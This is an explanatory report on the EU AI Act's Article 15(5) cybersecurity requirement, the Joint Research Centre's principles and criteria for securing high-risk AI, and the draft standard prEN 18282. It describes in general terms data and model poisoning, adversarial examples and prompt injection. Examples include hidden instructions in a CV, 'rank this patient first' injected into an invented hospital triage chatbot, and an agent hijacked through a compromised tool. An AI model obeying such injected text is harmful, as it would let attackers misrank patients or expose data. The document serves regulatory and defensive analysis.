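# The Joint Research Centre's analysis of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and the draft standard prEN 18282

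## What does the AI Act require on cybersecurity, and who writes the details?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its main obligations concern high-risk systems, whose uses the Act lists as able to seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes that the Act names, such as biometric identification.

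The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attack, among other things. It states this requirement in a few sentences and leaves the technical detail to European standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting at the request of the European Commission. In 2023 and 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published analyses of what the requirement means and what a standard for it should contain. JRC reports do not bind the Commission.

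### The requirement in Article 15(5)

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must comply with it. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Paragraph 4 deals with robustness against errors and faults, such as a model misreading a road sign because of snow, and paragraph 5 deals with attacks, such as a sticker designed to make the model misread the sign. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial causes of unintended outputs and non-adversarial ones, such as a shift between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

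The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, begins with a general duty for high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system. This duty covers the whole AI system, including the trained model, interfaces, databases, sensors, and other software and hardware. It therefore applies even when an attacker breaks into the database behind the model and leaves the model alone. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a recital (one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act) adds that providers should also take account, as appropriate, of the underlying ICT infrastructure.

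The Act also requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks. It sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no particular defence, so two providers subject to the same requirement may need very different measures. To determine which measures it needs, each provider must first work out what an attacker could do to its system and what the consequences would be.

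The last part concerns AI-specific vulnerabilities, weaknesses that come from how AI works. Here the solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of threats:

- Data poisoning: an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.
- Model poisoning: an attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model, that the provider then builds into its own training.
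- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an attacker crafts an input that makes a finished model err, often with changes a person would hardly notice.
- Confidentiality attacks: an attacker extracts secrets from the system, such as personal data from the training set or the workings of the model itself.
- Model flaws: the model has a weakness of its own that an attacker can exploit.

The general duty covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Stealing training data alters none of these, so confidentiality attacks are covered mainly because the paragraph lists them. An employee who poisons the provider's own data is hard to call an unauthorised third party, yet the sentence on data poisoning is not limited to third parties. A standard has to settle such questions before anyone can test a product against it.

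### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act follows the EU's usual method for product safety, in which legislators set the essential requirements and standards bodies work out how to meet them. The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision asking CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) to write standards. The two bodies may refuse. If they accept, a working group of experts drafts the text, and the draft goes out for comment before adoption. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

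That publication gives a harmonised standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. Each harmonised standard therefore needs an annex, Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the Act's articles and lists anything the standard leaves out.

A provider may also prove that its system satisfies Article 15(5) without applying the standard, for example through its own tests and documentation, but it then loses the presumption. Some manufacturers may also lose the option of avoiding an outside assessment. Certain EU product laws offer that option to manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer may use it for a product with high-risk AI only if it has also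 applied harmonised standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It may instead apply common specifications, which are rules the Commission may adopt as a fallback when standards are missing.

CEN and CENELEC gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, by the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), places it in the middle of three tiers, between the global AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC and national committees such as Germany's. The Commission allows JTC 21 to build on ISO and IEC standards only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

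JTC 21's Working Group 5 (JTC 21/WG 5) handles cybersecurity. It is drafting prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". CEN's *prEN 18282* page lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the draft's public enquiry.

Two other European bodies have a stake in the group's work: ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably for the cybersecurity standard, to look for ways to cooperate with it, and to report on how they have done so. ENISA's formal position is weaker because the current request does not mention it. It influences the work through its publications and a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum, where CEN, CENELEC and ETSI also sit. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) surveyed existing and planned standards,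 looked for gaps, and compared the activities of JTC 21 and ETSI with the requirements of the draft Act.

### The 2023 and 2025 requests

The Commission has made the request twice. It adopted the first version on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so it asked for standards in support of "Union policy on artificial intelligence". It adopted the replacement on 23 June 2025, with the Act in force, and asked for harmonised standards in support of the Act itself. Both versions list cybersecurity eighth among ten subjects and set out its requirements in section 2.8 of Annex II, but the text of that section differs a good deal between them.

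In 2023 the Commission said the standards had to provide suitable organisational and technical solutions against malicious third parties who try to alter an AI system's use, behaviour or performance or to compromise its security properties. Where appropriate, those solutions had to prevent and control attacks on AI-specific assets, for example through data poisoning or adversarial examples, and attacks on the system's digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a page from an EU project on ICT standards, repeats the Commission's description almost word for word.

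The 2025 version is much shorter. Section 2.8 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(5)", but describes no solutions itself.

The new section widens the task in some respects. The standard must now cover model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which the 2023 passage did not name. It must also cover detection, response and resolution, where the earlier text had only prevention and control. The new section no longer mentions organisational solutions or the ICT infrastructure, but both remain in the request, because the general part of Annex II permits process-based specifications and requires the drafters to take full account of the Act's recitals, including the one on infrastructure. The Commission presented the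 replacement as a matter of legal alignment and new deadlines, and stated that the technical content should stay the same.

The drafters used both the request and the Act from the start. The proposal that launched the project, published on the website of the British standards body BSI, is based on a May 2022 draft of the request and the March 2024 version of the Act.

Harmonised standards on all ten subjects must include, where applicable, methods for verification, validation and testing, along with objectively verifiable criteria. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental or too immature. The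 limit matters more for AI security than for a field such as encryption, where good practice is old and settled. If a defence against adversarial examples exists only in recent papers, JTC 21/WG 5 does not have to require it.

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original and the revised deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first request called for a final report by 30 April 2025 and was due to expire on 28 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) proposed changing these dates after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The adopted replacement moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after it was adopted, and the expiry date to 28 February 2027. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional package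 of measures to speed up the work. A year later they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and the others were still in development. As of early December 2026, the request under which JTC 21/WG 5 is working expires in less than three months.

### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

Both versions of section 2.8 also refer the drafters to the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", in practice most connected hardware and software. The 2023 request referred to the Commission's proposal of September 2022. Under the 2025 request, the drafters must take due account of the essential requirements in Annex I of the adopted regulation.

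Many high-risk AI systems will fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares their providers some duplicate work. If the system and the manufacturer's processes meet that law's essential requirements, the system also counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to the extent that the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, covers those Article 15 requirements. On this reading, a declaration that covers passwords and software updates but omits data poisoning would not be enough for data poisoning. Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness.

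In July 2026 the European Union also added the rule to the AI Act, in a new Article 42(3), to make the link more visible. The legislators stated that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

### When the obligations apply

No provider has to comply with Article 15(5) yet. The requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, among other reasons.

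A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may generally keep selling units of it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Some AI systems will therefore remain on sale after 2027 without the protections of Article 15(5).

### An objection to relying on standards bodies

Leaving the detail to CEN and CENELEC has drawn criticism. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, the legal scholar Federica Casarosa (2024) argued that standards can support security only if their content and the procedure behind them are up to date, comprehensive, transparent and trustworthy, and that the Act ensures none of this. In her view, the cybersecurity requirements lack detail, ENISA has only an advisory role, stakeholders have too little say, and nobody has to revise the standards as attacks change. She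 also pointed to the awkward position of CEN and CENELEC, which sit on the advisory forum that the Commission consults about standardisation requests and also receive those requests.

Parts of Casarosa's argument are weaker than others. She read Article 15 as covering only the training of models, and said it misses model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by observing its predictions. But the final text names confidentiality attacks, as well as adversarial examples, which target models already in use. Her strongest criticism of closed procedures concerns common specifications, which the Commission would write itself. She treats European standard-setting as more open by comparison.

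The main answer to Casarosa is that the Commission must check what CEN and CENELEC write. EU standardisation law obliges it to assess whether a standard complies with the request, and to publish the standard's reference only if the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. The 2025 wording makes that check easier, since a draft that left out model poisoning would plainly fall short of "all elements". The request also obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they involved smaller companies and societal groups. But it sets no timetable for revising the standards, so Casarosa's point about ageing rules stands.

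A check at the end also doesn't show who shaped the text. Kris Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, had already asked how the Commission would verify that the public interest prevails when some participants have business models that may not serve it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, later complained to the European Ombudsman about the same process. The Ombudsman took up the matter in a letter to the Commission's President, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

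Assessing a standard also takes much the same knowledge of cybersecurity threats as writing common specifications, and Casarosa doubted that the Commission's internal committees know enough to write them. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is one source of that knowledge for the Commission. Its October 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, describes characteristics that the Act's standards should have, and an earlier JRC report sets out four principles for securing high-risk AI systems.

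## What are the JRC's four principles for securing high-risk AI systems?

The four principles come from the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a JRC report of September 2023. Staff of the JRC wrote it with colleagues from DG CONNECT, the Commission department that had prepared the AI Act proposal. According to its disclaimer, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The principles are:

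1. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, and not directly to the model.
2. Compliance requires a security risk assessment.
3. Providers should combine proven cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls, and keep doing so throughout the system's life.
4. Mature techniques cannot fully secure AI models, so other parts of the system must compensate, and some systems may be unable to comply.

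The authors had already presented four points in slides in June 2023, a few weeks after the Commission adopted its first standardisation request.

### The version of the Act behind the report

Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act in 2023, so the JRC worked from the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The proposal set out the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(4) and explained it in recital 51, which are now Article 15(5) and recital 76. The proposed paragraph named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and the legislators later extended that list.

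The definition of an AI system also changed. The 2021 proposal defined it as software developed with techniques listed in an annex, such as machine learning. The adopted Act defines it as a "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The four principles still hold after these changes, but a provider that took its list of threats from the proposal would miss some.

### The whole system

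The JRC report concludes that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement does not apply directly to each internal component of an AI system. A model is one such component, and it needs other software to feed it data and act on its outputs. For example, a car may still be safe when its model misreads a road sign with a sticker on it, if the car checks the result against a map of speed limits.

The adopted Act supports this reading. Recital 97 repeats, almost word for word, the JRC's statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The AI Office (2025), the Commission body that oversees much of the Act's application, also described the law in its slides as focused on AI systems. Article 55 does impose a cybersecurity duty for models, but only for the most powerful general-purpose ones. This duty was not in the 2021 proposal, and its addition strengthens the JRC's case because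 the legislators wrote a separate duty for models where they wanted one.

The list of threats in Article 15(5) applies only "where appropriate", and a provider can argue that a particular attack cannot reach its system. The list therefore does not necessarily require every provider to harden its model, although the threats are largely attacks on models and their training data, which could suggest otherwise.

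Although the requirement applies to the whole AI system, the provider still has to consider the model, because the system has failed if a manipulated output leads to a harmful decision. The provider remains responsible even when it bought the model from another company, and it may then need information about training and testing that only the supplier has.

### The security risk assessment

Article 15(5) requires a provider's cybersecurity measures to be appropriate to the risks, so the JRC calls for a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account. It treats this assessment as a separate exercise within the risk management that Article 9 already requires.

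Under Article 9, the provider looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those unrelated to attacks. In the security risk assessment, it examines the system's components, who can reach them and what an attacker could do with each. This shows how an attacker could cause the serious outcomes identified under Article 9. The provider can then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

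One reason to keep them apart is that attacks do not follow ordinary failure rates. If a model went wrong on one input in a million, accidents would be rare, but an attacker who found that input could use it repeatedly.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) offers some support for assessing each system separately. The study compared six widely researched attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI at work. All six were possible in practice, but not against every system, because outsiders' access varied. Few of the reported settings were vulnerable. A provider that defended against all six without checking which ones applied to its system would probably waste effort.

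Article 15 does not mention a security risk assessment, but Recital 77 of the AI Act refers to one for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. That assessment should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Although the recital concerns only one route to compliance, it shows that the legislators had a similar exercise in mind.

Another argument for the assessment is that the Act's list of threats will become outdated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the list poorly suited to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention, often by using other software. It argues that the Act's risk management requirements partly make up for this, because providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that considered only the listed threats could overlook what an attacker might make an agent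 do.

### Ordinary and AI-specific controls

The JRC report's third principle is an integrated approach that combines proven cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls. An AI system runs on ordinary computers and networks, so an attacker with a stolen password may be able to replace the model, however well the provider trained it. But encryption and passwords do nothing against a legitimate user who submits a manipulated image, so the system also needs AI-specific controls.

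In practice this means several layers of protection. A provider might check where its training data came from, test the model with hostile inputs, restrict access to the finished model and watch for unusual behaviour in use. The work has to continue after the sale because retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data, and researchers keep finding new attacks.

Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If a second language model checks the inputs to the first, one cleverly worded text may get past both. A database rule that blocks access to other people's records does not depend on how the attacker words the request.

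Six national cybersecurity agencies have since given similar advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian agency ASD's ACSC wrote with partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The organisation could have limited the damage by following an old security rule and giving each component only the access it needs.

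### Systems that may be unable to comply

The fourth principle matters most to providers. The JRC accepts that the state of the art for securing models has limits, but says a system with an imperfectly secured model may still comply with the law if the provider effectively mitigates the risks through measures outside the model. It warns that this may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

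The full text of the report adds that such systems might still comply if their designers introduce new security controls of proven effectiveness. This condition is hard to meet, since there has been little time to test a new control. The harmonised standard may not help much either, since it does not have to cover experimental techniques.

The wording of the adopted Act favours the JRC's stricter view that a provider has not necessarily complied once it has done everything currently possible. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but the duty concerning attacks in Article 15(5) has no such qualification. Article 15(5) requires only "appropriate" solutions, but this means appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and a lack of good defences does not make a risk smaller. Still, Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity,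 not perfect security, so some remaining risk must be lawful.

### The same model in two systems

The JRC report mentions a system that runs locally and whose inputs an attacker cannot control. The example below contrasts such a system with a chatbot on the internet. The company, its products and their security measures are invented.

Suppose a company sells hospitals two products that rank emergency patients by urgency, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. Both contain the same language model. The first runs on a locked ward computer with no network connection. Nurses enter measurements and pick symptoms from a list. The second is a chatbot on the hospital's public website. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and the chatbot can open medical records and book emergency appointments.

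In both products, the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the text it is supposed to assess. If the text includes "rank this patient first", the model may follow that instruction.

The company begins with the whole system, because an attacker could use any part of it. For the ward tool, that means the model, the computer, the entry form and the process for installing updates. The chatbot also has a website, a login service, a booking tool and a connection to the records database.

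The security risk assessment then produces very different results for the two systems. Outsiders can't enter text into the ward tool, so the weakness is hard to exploit there. The more realistic threats are a dishonest employee and someone who tampers with the model before installation. Anyone on the internet can try to exploit the weakness in the chatbot, as often as the website allows. A successful attacker could jump the queue or read another patient's record. Under Article 9, the company would treat delayed care as a serious harm in both cases, but an attacker could cause it much more easily through the chatbot.

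Mostly ordinary controls may be enough for the ward tool: staff accounts, a locked room, a check that nobody has altered the model file, and a form that rejects impossible values. The company would still test the model, but might reasonably skip costly training to resist malicious instructions. The chatbot would need that training or something similar, plus limits on repeated attempts and monitoring of suspicious conversations.

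Even then, the chatbot's model could be fooled, so the company has to limit what a fooled model can do. The database could release only the logged-in patient's record, whatever the model requests. A nurse could review the ranking before it affects anyone's care, and fixed rules could send every patient who reports chest pain straight to a member of staff.

If a hospital wanted the chatbot to rank patients and allocate scarce appointments without human review or fixed rules, little would prevent a manipulated output from delaying a patient's care. The company might then be unable to comply without changing the product.

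### What the system-level reading leaves unclear

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte, Rateike and Finck, finds legal shortcomings in Article 15 and a gap between its terms and those of machine-learning research. They read both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. They hope that harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and new ways of measuring performance will help close the gap.

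Part of the difficulty is deciding what to test. Machine learning researchers often measure how well a model withstands an attack, whereas Article 15 sets requirements for systems. The JRC's first principle establishes that the legal requirements apply to the system, but it does not explain how to combine test results for a model, a database and a human reviewer into a verdict on the whole. In the hospital example, the complete chatbot might pass a test that the model fails, but only if the nurse notices the wrong ranking.

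The Act is also vague about how much security is enough. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, but it does not define consistent performance. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. A security risk assessment gives the provider a reasoned basis for deciding how much risk to accept, but does not guarantee that an authority would accept the same risk.

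### Are models still hard to secure?

The most direct recent support for the fourth principle comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It examines prompt injection, the kind of attack used in the hospital example, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes. In the article's example, a CV contains hidden instructions for a recruitment system to approve the candidate.

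SQL injection is an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can stop it by making the database treat whatever a user enters as data. This fix doesn't work for a language model, because the model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it and has no built-in division between instructions and data. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection.

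The recommended response is close to the JRC's. Developers should rely on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and should log its activity to catch attacks early. When a model processes text from a stranger, for example, it should have no more access than the stranger would. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for the system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

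ASD's ACSC and its partners went further in May 2026 and advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A provider following that advice probably could not use an agent to rank emergency patients, even though the advice did not use "low-risk" in the AI Act's sense.

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the success rate of prompt injection had declined over time, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why it is so important to limit the number of attempts on a public chatbot.

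Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The small number of incidents may mean that the danger is overstated, or that organisations have not yet given these systems enough access to make attacks worthwhile.

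Much of this evidence concerns language models, and many high-risk systems use simpler models. But the US standards institute NIST has warned that the available defences for machine learning in general have significant limits, including those against manipulated training data and hostile inputs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. The fourth principle therefore still holds in general terms. Whether a particular system can comply depends on its model, who can access it and what the rest of the system can prevent.

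### Three challenges for providers and assessors

Four JRC researchers returned to the subject in *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024), published in *IEEE Access*. They identified three obstacles to meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirement: the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, the assessment of AI-specific risks, and the development of systems that are secure by design.

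The four principles are harder to apply than the 2023 report might suggest. A security risk assessment is the basis for choosing every other measure, but the researchers count assessing AI-specific risks among the unsolved problems. It is also difficult to write one procedure for all AI technologies, because a test that suits an image classifier, for example, may reveal little about a chatbot.

Secure design means dealing with attacks before the system is finished, while the provider can still choose a different model or remove a dangerous function. Developers need reliable methods to do this, but Hamon and colleagues found no established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI systems. They also found gaps in the methods for assessing whether these systems are secure. An assessor could confirm that the hospital chatbot had a nurse's review and a locked-down database, but would have no settled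 method for deciding whether those measures were enough.

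## What did the JRC say a cybersecurity standard should contain?

A cybersecurity standard could supply part of the method that assessors lack. In May 2023 the JRC checked how much of the proposed AI Act the planned standards would cover. In October 2024, with the Act in force, it published a policy brief on what the new standards should look like.

### What existing standards covered in 2023

*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the Act's requirements. The JRC released the analysis five days before the Commission adopted its first standardisation request. The analysis found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.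 It also suggested additions to the scope of future standards.

In cybersecurity, the partial coverage came mainly from the ISO/IEC 27000 family. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 lists controls, such as access restrictions. These standards cover much of ordinary security but are not adapted to AI. A company could follow them closely and never check whether someone had poisoned its training data. ISO and IEC had begun a standard on AI-specific threats, ISO/IEC 27090, but it was still at the preparatory stage.

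ENISA examined the same gap in its March 2023 study, which the JRC helped draft, so the two analyses were not fully independent. ENISA started from the view that AI is essentially software, and that software security standards can protect it if guidance explains how to apply them. For example, quality standards already deal with data manipulation, and guidance could explain that data poisoning is one form of it.

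ENISA also found problems that such guidance would not solve. ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation as a whole, but the right measures for an AI system depend on an analysis of that system. Existing standards did not fully address how to trace data and AI components to their origins, and they lacked metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning. Some research on adversarial examples and data poisoning was still too immature to standardise.

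### Where ISO/IEC 27090 and EN 304 223 stand now

Two standards on AI security have appeared since then, but neither gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what damage it could do, and how to detect and limit it. The standard offers guidance to organisations that develop or use AI, and concentrates on threats that concern the system's owner.

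ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is closer to what the Act needs. It contains binding provisions, worded with "shall", under 13 principles that cover the stages from design to disposal. For example, developers must document where they obtained public training data, because poisoning tends to be discovered only after training, if at all.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, so national standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 September 2026, but that does not make it a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every harmonised standard begins with a Commission request, and the Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU law for EN 304 223, while the catalogue entry for CEN's prEN 18282 lists the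 AI Act.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as helping to implement the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI has mapped the standard to the Act. A provider can still use either standard as evidence of good practice.

JTC 21 can draw on both documents, but under the European Commission's 2025 request, it may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers providers to another standard that addresses it. JTC 21/WG 5 therefore could not cover the cybersecurity requirement with one sentence telling providers to apply ISO/IEC 27090.

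### Eleven criteria for a cybersecurity standard

The first six criteria below come from the short entry on cybersecurity in the Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief, and the other five come from its general part on qualities that all the Act's standards should share. The brief draws on the final Act and the 2023 request, and presents the result as its authors' own view. All the sample clauses are invented.

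1. The standard requires a security risk assessment and a mitigation plan. Threats and countermeasures change constantly, so a fixed list of protections would soon be out of date.
   - Would pass: "The provider shall assess what an attacker could do with each component of the system, and plan a measure for every risk that it does not accept."
   - Would fail: "The provider shall install the protections listed in Annex A."

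2. It sets security objectives mainly for the whole system. The reason is the one behind the 2023 principles: defences for models and datasets are imperfect.
   - Would pass: "A manipulated input shall not give a user access to another person's data."
   - Would fail: "The model shall recognise every manipulated input."

3. It requires providers to verify the objectives through testing. A plan shows what the provider intended, while a test gives evidence of whether the protection works.
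   - Would pass: "The provider shall carry out the attacks identified in the risk assessment on the complete system, and record how many succeed."
   - Would fail: "The provider shall declare that the system is secure."

4. It covers AI-specific vulnerabilities. A standard that left them out would not fully cover Article 15(5).
   - Would pass: "The provider shall check the origin and content of training data before use, and keep an earlier version of the model that it can restore."
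   - Would fail: "The provider shall encrypt its training data." Encryption does not help if the data were already poisoned when the provider collected them.

5. It uses existing controls for the underlying infrastructure. The ISO/IEC 27000 family already offers suitable controls for it.
   - Would pass: "The provider shall select access controls from ISO/IEC 27002 for the servers that store the model, and test them."
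   - Would fail: "An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shall be sufficient proof of the system's cybersecurity."

6. It fits together with the standards on data quality and robustness. A measure that serves one requirement can undermine another.
   - Would pass: "After removing suspicious training data, the provider shall check again that the remaining data represent the people affected by the system."
   - Would fail: "The provider shall remove all unusual records from the training data." In a medical system, this could remove patients with rare diseases.

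7. It addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, and a company may lose little from an attack that seriously harms someone else.
   - Would pass: "The provider shall rate each risk by the harm that an attack could cause to the people affected."
   - Would fail: "The provider shall choose controls according to its own risk tolerance." ETSI has a similar provision in EN 304 223, which lets system operators weigh the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance".

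8. It focuses on the product, from the first design to its use after sale. A well-run company can still sell an insecure product.
   - Would pass: "The provider shall repeat the security tests on the product whenever it retrains the model."
   - Would fail: "The provider shall appoint a security officer and review its security policy every year."

9. It contains verifiable requirements. A document with only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it gives an authority nothing definite to check.
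   - Would pass: "The provider shall limit repeated queries, justify the limit in the risk assessment and show that the system enforces it."
   - Would fail: "The provider should consider limiting repeated queries."

10. It applies across sectors and types of system, as far as possible. The Act covers very different products, so the core requirements have to suit all of them, with extra rules for particular technologies where necessary.
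    - Would pass: "The provider shall identify every way in which an outsider can supply input, and test each one."
    - Would fail as a general requirement: "The provider shall test the system with altered photographs." It would suit a supplement on image recognition.

11. It covers modern AI, including high-risk systems built on general-purpose models. The request does not cover the Act's separate obligations for those models, but a high-risk system that contains one still has to comply.
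    - Would pass: "The provider shall test the finished system against hidden instructions, including when another company supplied the model."
    - Would fail: "This standard does not apply to components that the provider did not train."

The JRC's approach differs most clearly from ENISA's in the ninth criterion. ENISA relied heavily on guidance for applying existing standards to AI. Such guidance might well improve security, but it would not be enough for a harmonised standard. The JRC also warned that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be highly counterproductive.

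### Precise requirements for very different systems

The JRC asks for clear and explicit requirements, but accepts that a standard cannot prescribe concrete security measures in advance for every AI system. It would therefore have the standard specify the risk assessment, the security objectives and how to verify them, and let the provider choose the measures. It recommends a similar approach for logging, accuracy and human oversight.

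It is hard to decide when a test result is good enough. A limit of one successful attack in every thousand attempts might be needlessly strict for the hospital's ward computer and far too lax for its public chatbot, which could receive thousands of messages a day. But if each provider sets its own limit, it can choose one its product already meets.

A standard can restrict that choice without imposing a single number. It could require the provider to set the limit before testing, derive it from the harm that a successful attack could cause, and explain the reasoning to an assessor. The European Commission's 2025 request requires standards to cover at least a range of technical solutions, from which providers can choose according to the system's intended purpose. According to StandICT.eu's page on prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, the draft provides objective criteria for decisions about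 technical solutions.

The assessor still has to judge whether the provider's reasoning is sound. ENISA found in 2023 that no standard adequately described the skills needed to audit and test AI systems, including their cybersecurity. Vague requirements would make that gap worse and would probably hurt small companies most, since they can least afford specialists to interpret the requirements.

### New kinds of AI and mature defences

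The JRC wants the drafters to "fully consider state-of-the-art AI techniques", including generative AI, but the Commission, in its request, does not expect standards to rely on experimental research. These positions can be reconciled because the JRC is referring to the systems that need protection, while the Commission is referring to the techniques that a standard can reasonably require.

A standard can therefore protect a new kind of system with existing defences, for example by requiring the provider of an AI agent to restrict the agent's access and log its actions. ETSI acknowledges in EN 304 223 that some risk will remain.

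It is harder to base testing on mature techniques. ENISA observed that researchers' results are often not comparable, so it is not always clear which defence works under which conditions. A standard that prescribed today's attacks would gradually become too easy to pass. If it required providers to use whatever attacks were current at the time of testing, two companies with similar products might run very different tests. The published standard ISO/IEC 27090 gives them a shared description of the main threats, but it does not provide a benchmark.

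Systems that continue to learn after sale are the hardest case. The 2025 request explicitly includes them, but ENISA warned that attackers can easily poison such models and that checking incoming data in real time is very challenging. In 2023, the continuous validation and monitoring these systems would need were still research topics. A standard could instead require the provider to collect new data, check them and test the retrained model before releasing it. These techniques are mature, but the system would then learn only in batches. A provider whose product depends on learning immediately would have to redesign it.

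## How closely does prEN 18282 follow the JRC's criteria, and did the JRC shape it?

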